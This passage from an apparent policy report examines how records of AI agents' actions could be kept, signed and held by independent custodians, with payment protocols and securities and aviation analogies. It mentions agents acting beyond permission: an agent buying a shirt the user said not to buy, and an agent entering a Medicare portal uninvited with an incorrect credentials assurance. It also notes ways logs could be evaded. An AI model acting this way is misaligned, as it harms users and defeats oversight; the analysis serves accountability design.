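The drawback is that users would lose some of their power to delete records. A reasonable compromise would let them erase searches and drafts at any time, but keep records of purchases, payments and messages to other people, along with the related instructions and approvals, until the time for complaints has passed. A user could then clear a conversation about an illness but could not erase threats they had used an agent to send.

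### People harmed by someone else's agent

A private log does little to help people who never used the agent. In an earlier example, an office agent sent an email that disclosed something it should not have. If the email contained a customer's medical details, the customer is the one harmed, but the user is the employee who gave the agent the task. The customer may not know that an agent wrote the email, let alone who has the log.

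The draft AI AGENT Act would give this customer no right to the record, because the agent would owe its records only to the user. The Act's complaint procedure is for users, large platforms and agents. The Act would also set up a group of government agencies to develop proposals against harm from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake", but only harm to businesses and the government.

If the agent ignored the employee's instructions, the employee may want to help the customer prove it, since both would benefit. The employee's log could provide that proof without the operator's cooperation. But if the employee caused the leak, they could lose their job because of the log, and they may deny having kept one.

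A court could order the employee or the employer to produce the log, but only after the customer has found out whom to sue, and only if the log still exists by then. For auditing, *The Oversight Fallacy* recommends that organisations using agents secure access to logs, independent assessment and clear retention rules before they adopt a system. Passi and Singh say that such access should not depend on a vendor's goodwill after something has gone wrong. An employer could negotiate for it, but the customer can't, because they have no contract with the vendor.

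Copies held by a second party help the customer only if that party can read them and has to answer a stranger's request for them. A timestamping service could confirm that the employee's log existed on the day of the leak, but not what the agent wrote. The email provider could produce the message, but probably not the instruction that led to it. The operator may have both the message and the instruction, but the customer could sue it next.

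## Each party keeps and signs its own part

The user, the operator and the counterparty could each write down what they saw, sign it and keep it, so nobody would have to hold the whole record. A party that wanted to lie would then need a story that matched records it couldn't change. In the shirt dispute, the operator could delete the checkout from its log, but the retailer would still have the order. If the operator invented an approval, it would lack the user's signature.

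The parties wouldn't have to agree on a neutral custodian beforehand, and a single break-in or court order would expose only part of the evidence. Retailers, payment services and operators already keep most of these records, so they would mainly need to sign the records and make them fit together.

How well this works depends on what each party signs, and a party's best evidence is usually something another party signed. Suppose one agent asks another for an economy seat and gets business class. If each operator signs only its own log, the request may appear as "economy" in one log and "any class" in the other, and a reader can tell that one is wrong but not which. If the first agent signs its request and the second signs a receipt for it, each side holds a statement that the other can't deny having made.

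### A ticket booked through three agents

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) applies this idea to chains of agents. In its example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong.

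Their proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It isn't a standard, and the task force has not adopted it. The current version dates from 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027, and its record formats are only illustrations so far. For the flight, the records might look like this:

| Record | Who makes it | Possible contents |
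|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The software the user talks to | The request for a cheap flight and any later approvals |
| Delegation | Each agent that passes on part of the task | Permission to book, with a price limit and an expiry time |
| Action | Each agent | The request it sent to the next agent or service |
| Service | The airline's booking system | The request as it arrived and the ticket issued |
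| Authorisation transition | Any party involved in a change of permission | The user raises the price limit |

Every record has a *trace identifier*, which stays the same for the whole task, and a reference to the event that led to it. An investigator can use these to work backwards from the ticket. If the user's agent asked for economy and the booking agency's agent asked the airline for business class, the agency's agent is at fault. If the first request contained no limit on price or class, the user's agent left out the word "cheap".

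Ganesan proposes a rule that would make some of these faults easier to detect. When an agent hands a task to another agent, the new permission may cover only services, actions and times that the original permission covered. A business-class booking would then break the rule if the original permission explicitly limited bookings to economy.

The trace identifier can be sent in the headers of web requests or inside an access token. The agent carries the identifier, and the design assumes that the agent may misbehave. A faulty agent could drop an identifier from a header or replace it with one from another task. If the identifier is inside a token that the issuer has signed, the agent can't change it undetected, but it could still present a token from an earlier task, which is roughly what the shirt agent did.

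*Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026) suggests linking records through a digest of the action. Each party computes the digest independently, so nobody relies on the agent to pass along a number. But the digests match only if the parties describe the action in the same bytes. They also link only records of the same action, so they can't connect an instruction to the purchase that followed it.

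This draft is at an even earlier stage. It divides the evidence into four questions: whether the agent had permission, which person authorised the action, what the agent did, and whether the software enforced the rules. It answers only the question about the person and has placeholders for the other three.

### Stores run by the agent's own operator

In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, an *audit store* collects the records, puts them in a common format and makes them available to authorised auditors. A transparency log registers each important record and returns a receipt as proof that the record existed. The log can hold only a digest while the conversation is stored elsewhere.

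In this design, the parties make their own records but don't necessarily keep them. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the store to be separate from the agent because an outsider can't establish what an agent did from the agent's own record alone. They say the service that signs and registers records must be independent for the design to deliver accountability.

The paper also allows a version without an outside store. Each agent runs its own store and sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. The paper warns that this requires more trust in the operator, which runs both the agent and the store that holds its records.

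Exchanging copies reduces that risk, because an operator can no longer delete the only copy. But agents exchange records only with the agents they deal with directly. In the flight example, the user's agent would have the booking agency's records but not the airline's, while the agency would have records from both sides. If the agency caused the mistake, it would hold the most evidence about it.

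### Receipts from the services an agent calls

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, removes the agent and its operator from the record-making altogether. The inspiration is Apple's AirTag, a tracking tag that can't report its own location and relies on passing iPhones to do it. In Figuera's protocol, called Sello, the services an agent visits report what it did:

1. The issuer of the agent's access token includes the user's public encryption key in the token and signs it. The agent can't substitute another key without breaking the signature.
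2. The agent presents the token to a service, such as a shop. The service checks it, then carries out the request or refuses.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and digests of what the agent sent and what it got back. A refusal also gets a receipt.
4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the user can read it, and signs the encrypted version with its own key.
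5. The service posts the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.
6. To review the agent's work, the user computes a digest of the token and searches the log for it. The user's software checks each receipt's proof and signature, then decrypts it.

The operator can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the services' signing keys. It also can't withhold one, because the user gets it from the log. But the user has to trust the token's issuer to include the right key, which would be a weakness if the operator issued its own agents' tokens.

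Receipts need little processing time or storage. On a laptop, Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes, however large the action, and a user could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds of processor time. The log ran on the same laptop, so the figures leave out the time needed to send a receipt over a network, but a service could send it after answering the agent.

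Sello wouldn't have helped the shirt buyer much. The retailer's receipt would prove that the agent placed an order, which nobody disputes, and the retailer never saw the instruction "do not buy". The protocol is more useful when an operator hides or denies an action, for example if its agent sent files to another company. Even then, the standard fields contain only digests, so the user would need the original files to work out which ones the agent had sent.

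Figuera acknowledges that if an agent calls no participating service, there are no receipts, and the user can't tell whether it did nothing or worked elsewhere. An agent that enters a website without permission, as OpenAI's did at the Medicare portal, would probably not present a token containing its user's key, so even a participating website couldn't issue a receipt.

A service that colludes with the operator can also sign a false receipt. If the supposed action would have involved several services, missing receipts from the others would look suspicious but wouldn't prove anything. The log's keeper could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. Users could guard against this by downloading the whole log, or services could post each receipt to several logs.

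Users who lose their decryption key can never read their past receipts. Figuera suggests that services could also encrypt receipts to a regulator, which could read them without the user's help. That might help someone harmed by another person's agent, such as the customer whose medical details an office agent emailed to the wrong person. But it would also let the regulator see many people's private business.

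The biggest obstacle is that services have no reason to take part, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero. One suggested remedy is to build on the EU AI Act's logging rules, but those bind the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and a shop that an agent visits is usually neither. Another is to make payment depend on issuing a receipt, which seems more promising because it gives the shop a reason to issue one.

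### What the payment protocols record

Merchants already have some reason to collect signed evidence, because it helps them contest disputed card payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) builds on that incentive. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its login standards.

According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, each purchase produces two signed authorisations, called mandates, and two receipts. The merchant first signs the contents of the cart. A *Checkout Mandate* then authorises the agent to buy that cart, and a *Payment Mandate* authorises the payment. The merchant and its payment processor each return a signed receipt. Both mandates contain the digest of the signed cart, which links the two.

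A user who is present approves the final cart on a screen controlled by ordinary software, not by a language model. A user who will be away approves limits in advance, such as acceptable items, merchants and amounts. The agent later signs the final mandates itself, and the merchant checks the cart against the limits before completing the sale.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification developed with Google, uses up to three layers of signatures. The provider of the payment credentials signs a credential that identifies the user and lasts about a year. The user's device signs either a final purchase, valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits, valid for 24 hours to 30 days. If the user set limits, the agent signs the final purchase in two parts, each valid for about five minutes. One part goes to the payment network and the other to the merchant, and a shared digest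 shows that they belong together.

| Record | Who signs it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 Checkout Mandate | User, or agent within the user's limits | Shopping agent and merchant |
| AP2 Checkout Receipt | Merchant | Shopping agent and merchant |
| AP2 Payment Mandate | User, or agent within the user's limits | Shopping agent, credential provider, network and payment processor |
| AP2 Payment Receipt | Payment processor | Shopping agent, credential provider, network and payment processor |
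| Mastercard: final payment under limits | Agent | Payment network |
| Mastercard: final checkout under limits | Agent | Merchant |

The last column doesn't include the user. AP2 lists the shopping agent among those who may be able to supply the records in a dispute, but not the user. Users have to ask the operator for proof of what they signed unless it sends them copies.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a "Trusted Agent Provider" model, in which the agent provider's key signs in place of the user's. The approval screen still has to run on ordinary software, so a misbehaving language model shouldn't be able to approve its own purchase. But if the user denies having approved anything, the bank has only the provider's claim that someone did.

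The records may also come from fewer parties than the table suggests. AP2 allows one company to run the shopping agent, the approval screen and the service that supplies the payment credentials. A merchant can supply its own payment processor. Four signed records could then come from two companies, and a false account from one would have to match only the other's records.

Both protocols leave out much of what happened before the purchase. AP2 doesn't cover how an agent turns a conversation into a mandate, or how one shopping agent delegates to another, so it couldn't resolve the flight example. Mastercard's software can enforce limits on the amount, the merchant and the payee, but brand, colour and size are only descriptive, so a shirt in the wrong size could pass every automatic check if the price and shop were right.

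### Luitel's five requirements

Luitel sets out what a system would need to settle the shirt dispute across all the companies involved:

| Requirement | For the shirt | Under AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie the account, the agent and the task together | The operator signs a record that names all three | A mandate can name the agent's key, but covers only the purchase |
| Set limits for the task | Search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, give no other agent the power to buy | Limits on purchases, but no mandate for a search without one |
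| Link the records | The operator, retailer and payment service store the same task reference | The cart's digest links the purchase to the payment |
| Check before each action | The retailer checks the signed limits and blocks the order | The merchant and payment companies check the mandates before the sale |
| Make later changes detectable | Each company protects its own records | Signatures protect the mandates and receipts, but not the operator's other logs |

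The check at checkout would have prevented the dispute. Under Luitel's proposal, the user would get a short note that the agent had searched three shops and tried to buy, but the purchase was blocked. AP2 should have a similar effect, because the merchant must receive a mandate before it completes the sale, and a user who only wanted suggestions would not have approved one. But the shirt agent bought through the user's existing account with an ordinary access token. If a retailer accepts those purchases as well as AP2 ones, an agent could still buy without a mandate.

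The operator still has a lot of influence in Luitel's version because it translates the user's instructions, such as "find me a shirt but do not buy it", into rules that other companies' software can check. The user approves the translation, and the operator keeps the original words so that investigators can compare the two if the translation was wrong.

Even perfect records wouldn't settle who pays for the shirt. Suppose the operator's software wrongly signed a mandate in the user's name, and the retailer checked it and shipped the order. The records would show that the retailer had followed the protocol, but not whether the operator, the bank or the user should lose the $30. That depends on the payment network's rules and national law, which a technical specification can't override. AP2's stated aim is to provide evidence that helps payment networks set their own liability principles. The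 protocol is also meant to work with bank transfers and digital currencies, whose refund rules differ from those for cards.

AP2 also puts retention and retrieval outside its scope. It gives no reason, but the companies involved fall under different privacy and financial laws, so it would be hard to set one retention period for all of them. Retrieval is a more immediate problem because the Payment Mandate contains only a digest of the cart. A bank that wants to know what the agent bought has to get the cart from the merchant or the shopping agent. The specification says an automatic way to request the cart would be very useful and suggests looking it up by the payment's transaction number, but leaves the details for later.

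Companies promise customers more than these specifications cover. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), writes that everyone in a dispute will be able to use a clear audit trail "to resolve it quickly and fairly". Mastercard's specification lists dispute resolution as out of scope.

### When one part is missing

Evidence split between several parties is complete only until one of them deletes its part. If the retailer keeps its order for seven years but the operator deletes the conversation after 30 days, the instruction "do not buy" is gone on day 31. The short lifetimes in the payment protocols limit only how long a mandate can authorise a purchase. A mandate that expires after five minutes can still serve as evidence years later if someone has kept it and the public keys needed to check its signatures.

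Companies could agree to keep records at least until the deadline for disputing a charge. They would then have to hold some personal data longer than they do now. Exchanging signed copies at the time of purchase would also help.

A party that refuses to take part is harder to deal with. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their design can't help when a service won't record what happened, or when the operators in every role collude. Mih and colleagues also leave both problems open. A missing record is also ambiguous, since the company may have lost it, withheld it or never made it.

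How much a missing record matters depends on whose it is. If the booking agency in the flight example keeps no records, an investigator can still compare what the user's agent sent with what the airline received. If the user's agent asked for economy and the airline received a request for business class, the agency is probably at fault, provided that the user's agent registered its request with an outside log before anyone complained. But if the user's agent kept no record, nobody can show that the original request included the word "cheap". If the airline kept none, nobody can check the agency's account of what it ordered.

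The card industry may fill some gaps with a shared service. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a proposal by EMVCo, a standards body owned by the large card networks, in which such a service could track the status of each mandate. A merchant could use it to check whether a customer's permission was still active, and a bank could check this later in a dispute. But the service would put part of the record back in one place, probably under the influence of companies that profit from the payments.

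Linking records also makes it easier to track people. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that a trace identifier lets companies connect an agent's activity, and therefore its user's, across all the services it visits. The accompanying data can reveal who took part and roughly how large the task was. Sello has a similar weakness. It encrypts the contents of each receipt, but anyone can see which service signed it and which token it belongs to. If an agent used the same token to visit a fertility clinic and a pharmacy, an observer could connect the two visits without reading either receipt.

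Luitel would limit this with a random reference that lasts for one task and is visible only to the companies involved. Those companies could still combine what they know about the task, and someone has to keep the reference until the dispute period ends. The payment protocols add some protection by showing each company only the details it needs, so a merchant doesn't have to see which other shops the user approved.

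Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or replacing the list of earlier participants with a code that only the originating side's data store can decode. This would make it harder for shops to match their records with each other. But an investigator would need access to that data store to reconnect the records, and an operator that runs it can again withhold evidence about its own agent. Encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it avoids this problem, but the companies have to agree on the auditor before anything goes wrong.

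## An independent custodian keeps the record

An operator, platform, user or counterparty may gain from losing or changing a record. A custodian with no stake in the agent's actions has no reason to do either. It could refuse an operator's request to delete an entry, keep the log after the operator closes, and show the shopper, the retailer and the bank the same record. Two companies whose agents had never interacted could each rely on the custodian the other already used.

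An independent custodian would help most where one party has all the evidence. OpenAI had the only full record of what its agent did in the Australian Medicare portal, and for eighteen days the agency in charge of the portal had an incorrect assurance about credentials. If a custodian had received the record's entries as the agent worked, the agency could have checked the assurance, provided the law gave it a right to ask.

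Published designs for agents rarely include any independent party. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only four clearly described checks by someone independent of the agent. Companies may have controls that they don't publish.

### The operator signs and the custodian keeps

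*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) describes in detail how a custodian could work. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is a general design for transparency logs from the Internet Engineering Task Force. Emirdag's document is an individual Internet-Draft from April 2026. The task force has not adopted it, and it expired on 15 October.

The draft gives the operator the job of making and signing records. An *evidence custodian* keeps them, and must be independent of the operator and have no financial or operational interest in how the agent behaves. The relying party arrives later and must be able to check a record without the operator's cooperation. For the shirt, the process would run as follows:

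1. The operator's capture software notices that the agent has placed an order and writes a record of it.
2. The software removes private details and signs what remains.
3. The custodian checks the format, the signature and the record's place in the sequence, and rejects the record if anything is wrong.
4. The custodian adds the record to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt with the record's number, its digest and the time it arrived.
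5. The bank later checks that the content matches its digest, that the digest fits the chain, that the operator's signature is valid, and that the record's number follows the one before.

The digest that links each record to the chain has four inputs:

chain digest = SHA-256(content digest ‖ previous chain digest ‖ time of the action ‖ agent's identifier)

The symbol ‖ means the software joins the inputs end to end. Because the time and the identifier are separate inputs, the bank can confirm which agent and time the operator gave without seeing the content.

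The custodian doesn't receive everything the agent does. Emirdag limits the log to *material actions*, each of which must produce exactly one record. An action is material if it meets at least one of five tests:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| It moves value | Paying an invoice |
| It makes, changes or ends a contract | Accepting a supplier's terms |
| It reads, changes or sends data that the law protects | Opening a medical file |
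| It materially affects a person's rights or interests | Refusing a loan |
| It changes an outside system in a way that is hard to undo | Reconfiguring another company's server |

The list is open-ended, and Emirdag advises operators to include any action with consequences that outsiders can observe. Recording only these actions keeps the log far shorter than a full transcript, but it leaves the operator to decide which actions qualify. For example, an office agent that emails a customer's medical details has sent protected data, but the operator's software may not record it if it doesn't recognise the details as medical.

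The shirt order meets the first two tests. The earlier searches and the user's instruction meet none. Emirdag's format has a field for limits the user sets, such as a maximum price, and "do not buy" could go there. But the field is optional, so the operator could leave it empty and the record would still pass every check. Any law that required custody for purchases should make this field compulsory. The format does require a session number, which would at least tie the order to other material actions from the same conversation.

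### What the numbering can reveal

An agent's records are numbered in order from zero. Suppose the shirt order is record 42, and someone at the operator deletes it before it reaches the custodian. The custodian's latest record is then 41, so it rejects record 43 when that arrives next. If the operator instead deletes its own copy of record 42 after sending it, the custodian still has the record.

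Like the hash chains described earlier, the numbering can't reveal an action that the operator's software never recorded. Emirdag argues that a gap is evidence of suppression even when an attacker controls the capture software, but this holds only if the software had already numbered the record. The draft also lets the custodian number records as they arrive, in which case a record that the operator withholds leaves no gap.

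An operator could also run a second copy of the agent under another identifier and never register it, because each identifier has its own chain and the operator assigns the identifiers. A chain that stops could belong to an idle agent or to one whose operator has stopped reporting. Ganesan's regular heartbeat would help tell the two cases apart.

The custodian's clock is more useful for detecting late records. A record must arrive within five minutes of its capture, but Emirdag sets no limit on the time between the action and the capture, and the operator supplies both times. An operator could wait for a complaint before recording the order. But the receipt shows when the custodian admitted the record, so the bank would see that it arrived three days after the charge.

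None of this establishes that a record is true. Emirdag defines evidence as showing what someone recorded and that nobody has altered it since. Emirdag also says that an operator and a custodian could collude to fabricate or suppress records undetected.

Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, has a commercial interest in the idea. It publishes the record format under an open licence, but according to Emirdag's *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026), the company's custody systems remain proprietary, and it controls changes to the format until a neutral committee takes over. Other firms may build competing custodians, and at least one, NordenSoft, has published a rival format (Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, June 2026). VERIDIC's interest doesn't make the design wrong, but it is a reason to notice that the draft doesn't say who chooses the custodian, who pays it or who checks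 that it is independent.

### Redaction receipts

A payment record could easily include a name, an address and a card number, which a custodian doesn't need. Before signing, the operator's software replaces each private field with a marker and adds a *redaction receipt*. The receipt records which field the software removed, when, and under which policy, along with a SHA-256 digest of the original value. The custodian never receives the value. If the delivery address later matters, anyone who still has it can show it to the bank, which computes its digest and compares it with the one in the receipt.

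For payments, credit decisions and actions involving protected data, the custodian must reject any record without at least one redaction receipt. This check is weak because the custodian can count the receipts but can't tell whether the operator removed the right fields. A record with the postcode redacted and the name still visible would pass. An operator could also redact the part that showed its own mistake, but the bank would see from the receipt that something was missing, and the operator would have to produce the original or explain why it couldn't.

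A digest may also fail to hide a short value. A card number usually has 16 digits, of which the first six or more identify the issuer and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. Someone who knows the issuer has at most a billion numbers to try, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in minutes. The usual remedy is to add a secret random string to the value before hashing it, but Emirdag's format hashes the value alone.

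Even someone who can't read a record's content can also see its number, the agent's identifier and the time of the action. Emirdag warns that an observer could use these to work out how busy an agent is. That matters little for one shopper, but a sudden run of payments by a company's treasury agent could interest a competitor.

### Appointing, paying and dismissing a custodian

Commercial firms, insurers, industry bodies and regulators could all do this work, and they would answer to different people:

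| Custodian | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Its own interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm | Operator | Operator | Operator, when the contract ends | Keeping the client |
| Insurer | Operator, by buying a policy | Operator, through premiums | Operator, by changing insurer | Paying fewer claims |
| Industry body | Member companies | Members, through fees | Members | Protecting the industry |
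| Regulator | Lawmakers | Taxpayers, or firms through a levy | Lawmakers | Its reputation and its own cases |

A commercial firm is the easiest custodian to set up, but it has the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it audits. It could usually please an operator without falsifying anything, for example by answering the shopper's requests slowly or accepting the operator's view that an action wasn't material.

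Insurers have a better reason to want accurate records, since they need them to set prices. Insurers in fields such as aviation already make cover conditional on documented controls, according to *Response to Consultation*, Erik P's submission to the Financial Stability Board. Erik P, a practitioner with patent applications in related technology, proposes tamper-evident receipts that insurers could use for claims. But after a loss, an insurer saves money if the record shows that the operator broke the terms of its policy. Insurers are therefore better suited to requiring operators to use a custodian than to keeping the records themselves.

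An industry body could set one format for everyone and would not depend on any single member, but its members would still share an interest in keeping embarrassing cases quiet. A regulator doesn't share that interest, but it is subject to political pressure, and it isn't neutral when a government department runs the agent.

The operator shouldn't both choose the custodian and pay it directly. Operators could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign custodians and pay them from it. A charge per record would reward operators for recording less. A small charge on each agent purchase, collected by the payment network, would avoid this, because the network counts purchases whether or not the operator logs them. Charging people to retrieve records would be worse, because it would deter a shopper with a $30 complaint. The fee should cover the whole retention period in advance,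 so that the record is kept even if the operator goes bankrupt.

### Investment advisers after Madoff

American investment advisers who control their clients' money generally have to keep it with a *qualified custodian*, such as a bank or a broker. Bernard Madoff's firm acted as its own custodian and produced its own account statements. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, those statements showed about $65 billion in client accounts, most of which had never existed. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency's staff had investigated Madoff several times without checking the supposed trades with an independent party.

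The SEC tightened its custody rule a year later. An adviser with custody now usually needs an annual surprise examination by an independent accountant, and must have good reason to believe that the custodian sends statements directly to clients at least quarterly. An adviser or its affiliate may still act as custodian, but then the accountant must be one that the US audit regulator inspects, and the custodian needs an annual report on its controls.

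Two parts of this rule would suit agents. First, statements go straight to the client, so the adviser can't rewrite them. An evidence custodian could likewise send the shopper a copy of the record without going through the operator. Second, an accountant who performs these surprise examinations and then resigns or is dismissed must file a statement with the SEC explaining any problems that contributed. Under a similar rule, an operator could still drop an awkward custodian, but the custodian would have to disclose any problems behind the dismissal.

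The comparison does not extend to completeness. An accountant can count the securities in an account and ask the client whether the total is right, and the client will discover a missing sum when trying to withdraw it. An evidence custodian has no such total to count, so it would also need the retailer's or the payment network's figures to notice that a record of the shirt order was missing.

The custody rule also shows how exceptions arise. In October 2026 the SEC proposed changes meant to let advisers trade at their own discretion without triggering burdensome custody requirements (Shaw, 2026, *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*). The proposal would also let advisers hold some clients' crypto assets themselves. *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) gives one reason, which is that a new crypto asset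 may exist for many months before any qualified custodian can handle it. New kinds of agent would probably face the same delay. The proposal isn't final, and the SEC still enforces the existing rules. That month it fined a New York adviser $175,000, partly for not submitting some accounts to an outside auditor (Law360, *SEC Fines Fund Adviser Over Outdated ID Theft Program*).

### Flight recorders

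An independent custodian takes over flight recorders only after something has gone wrong. The airline owns the recorders and carries two on every flight, one for readings from the aircraft's systems and one for sound from the cockpit. After a serious accident in the United States, the airline must preserve both until the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, takes them.

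Under international rules, the purpose of such an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. US law accordingly limits how others may use the evidence. The board may not publish the cockpit audio, though it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. People who sue the airline can get the recording only in limited circumstances, and they can't use the board's conclusions about the cause as evidence in a claim for damages. These limits make it easier for pilots to accept a microphone in the cockpit.

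A similar arrangement for agents would be cheap. Operators would keep their logs as they do now, in a protected form, and hand them to an investigator after a serious incident. No central store would hold everyone's shopping records, and most logs would expire on schedule, unread by outsiders.

Someone first has to notice the incident. An airline can't overlook a crash, but the agency that ran the Medicare portal noticed nothing for almost twelve weeks. Evidence can disappear even when everyone knows what happened. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours, and nobody switched it off in time after landing, so it recorded over the event. In the Jeju Air crash in South Korea that December, both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the impact, and handing them to a different custodian afterward could not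 recover those minutes.

For agents, a user's complaint could start the transfer. The operator would have to stop deletion at once and send the custodian a copy of the log within, say, two days. The limits on use would need to be different, because a rule that kept the record out of compensation claims would prevent a shopper from using it to get their money back. Such a rule would make more sense for investigations into why a model misbehaved, where operators might share more if they knew the material wouldn't be used in a lawsuit.

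### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a central database of orders and trades in US shares and options. Before it existed, regulators had to combine separate records to follow trading across several exchanges, a process that the SEC's *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) calls cumbersome and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a shared system. The SEC approved their plan in 2016.

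The CAT receives reports from more than one side. A broker reports that it sent an order to an exchange, and the exchange reports that it received it. If either report is missing, the other reveals the gap. Emirdag's custodian receives records only from the operator. If retailers and payment services also sent it records, it could look for purchases that the operator had left out.

Matching records this way requires accurate clocks. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that a pending proposal would require firms to keep most of the clocks they use to record trading within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and to retain their synchronisation logs for at least three years. Clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports could be off by up to a second. In Doğru's database test, described earlier, a three-second difference caused a false alarm.

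The database has cost far more than planned. The law firm Katten puts the annual cost at over $248 million, against an original estimate of $55.8 million. Development cost more than $1 billion, according to Jones Day's *Citadel Securities wins Eleventh Circuit decision invalidating SEC order* (2025), though Jones Day represented a trading firm that was suing over the costs. The SEC attributes part of the increase to much heavier trading than it had expected. Anyone budgeting for an archive of agents' actions would similarly have to forecast how much activity it would record, with less history to go on.

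The exchanges and FINRA ran the system, but a 2023 SEC funding order let them pass all their costs on to brokers. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the order as "arbitrary and capricious" but left the database in place (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). According to National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025), the court objected to this transfer of costs and to the SEC's reliance on outdated analysis.

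In March 2026, the SEC approved a new formula that bases fees on the number of shares traded, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves New Fee Model for Stock Trade Audit Trail* (2026). This at least doesn't reward firms for reporting less, but brokers still paid for a system that others managed. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade association for brokers, blames that structure for insular decisions and large cost overruns.

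Disputes over privacy have been just as persistent. The American Securities Association, one of the groups that challenged the funding order, calls the CAT a "honeypot" of investors' data. Randall's *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026) reports that the system must serve at least 3,000 users at once, including SEC and exchange staff and outside contractors. The association pointed to an SEC employee who had opened confidential case files at home without permission and let her adult son see them. He posted a screenshot on X in May 2025. The files came from the SEC's enforcement system, not the CAT, so the episode is little evidence of how secure the CAT is. It does show that a custodian's own staff can leak data without a hacker.

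Other critics object to collecting the data at all. The campaign group NCLA is challenging the CAT's existence in court and argues that it violates the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes Hester Peirce, then an SEC commissioner, defending people's right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing".

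In 2026 the SEC permanently ended the reporting of personally identifiable information to the Consolidated Audit Trail. The American Securities Association still objected, because a code links each investor's trades over time. A custodian that stored agents' records under user codes instead of names would probably face the same objection, and a household's purchases reveal more about it than its share trades do.

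On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database. The proposal would repeal Rule 613, have exchanges and brokers report directly to the SEC or a body it names, and fund the system with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The public can comment until 25 January 2027. In August, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had told the exchanges that the change would probably not be complete until late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*).

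Many of the firms whose trades or markets the CAT covers, including Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe, supported funding from Congress, according to Legis1. Their support isn't surprising, since they would no longer pay for the system. The government would then both control the CAT and pay for it, but Congress could also weaken it by cutting its budget. The SEC is also less insulated from politics than it used to be. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) notes that the commission has had only two members, both Republicans, since Peirce resigned in October.

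Fourteen years after Rule 613, the United States is still arguing over who should run the CAT and who should pay for it, even though the securities industry has long-established regulators and standard products. An archive of every action by every agent would start without either, which is a good reason to begin with a narrow set of actions, such as payments above a certain amount, and to settle the funding before anyone builds the system.

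### Thieves, subpoenas and small operators

A custodian that served many operators would attract the same thieves as the CAT, as well as lawyers seeking its records. If a court can order OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, it can give a similar order to a custodian, and that order could affect the customers of several operators at once.

The simplest defence is for the custodian to hold only digests. A thief would learn little from them, as long as the operator had added random strings to short values, and a court could demand almost nothing from the custodian. But then the custodian can't replace content that someone else has lost. If the operator deleted "do not buy", the custodian could prove that a record had existed and that the operator no longer had it. Whether that helps the shopper depends on how the law treats a missing record.

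For most purchases, it would be better to keep the content separate from the proofs. The operator and the user would each keep a copy of the content, and the custodian would keep only the digest and the time. The custodian would then have nothing worth stealing, and its digest would show which copy was genuine if the two differed. For large payments or decisions about credit, a second company could store the content in encrypted form, with the keys held elsewhere. A court would then have to ask the key holder for one transaction instead of seizing the whole store. The drawback is that the additional company could also fail or lose something.

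Someone who holds readable content doesn't have to show all of it to everyone. Shi and DiFranzo argue that people need different views of a record, all linked to the same action identifier and source. An auditor needs to see permissions and the version of the policy that applied. The customer whose medical details an office agent emailed to a stranger may need only that action, the authority the agent claimed, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the mistake corrected. This would help people who never used the agent, whom private logs mostly leave out. Someone would still have to check that the person asking is the customer.

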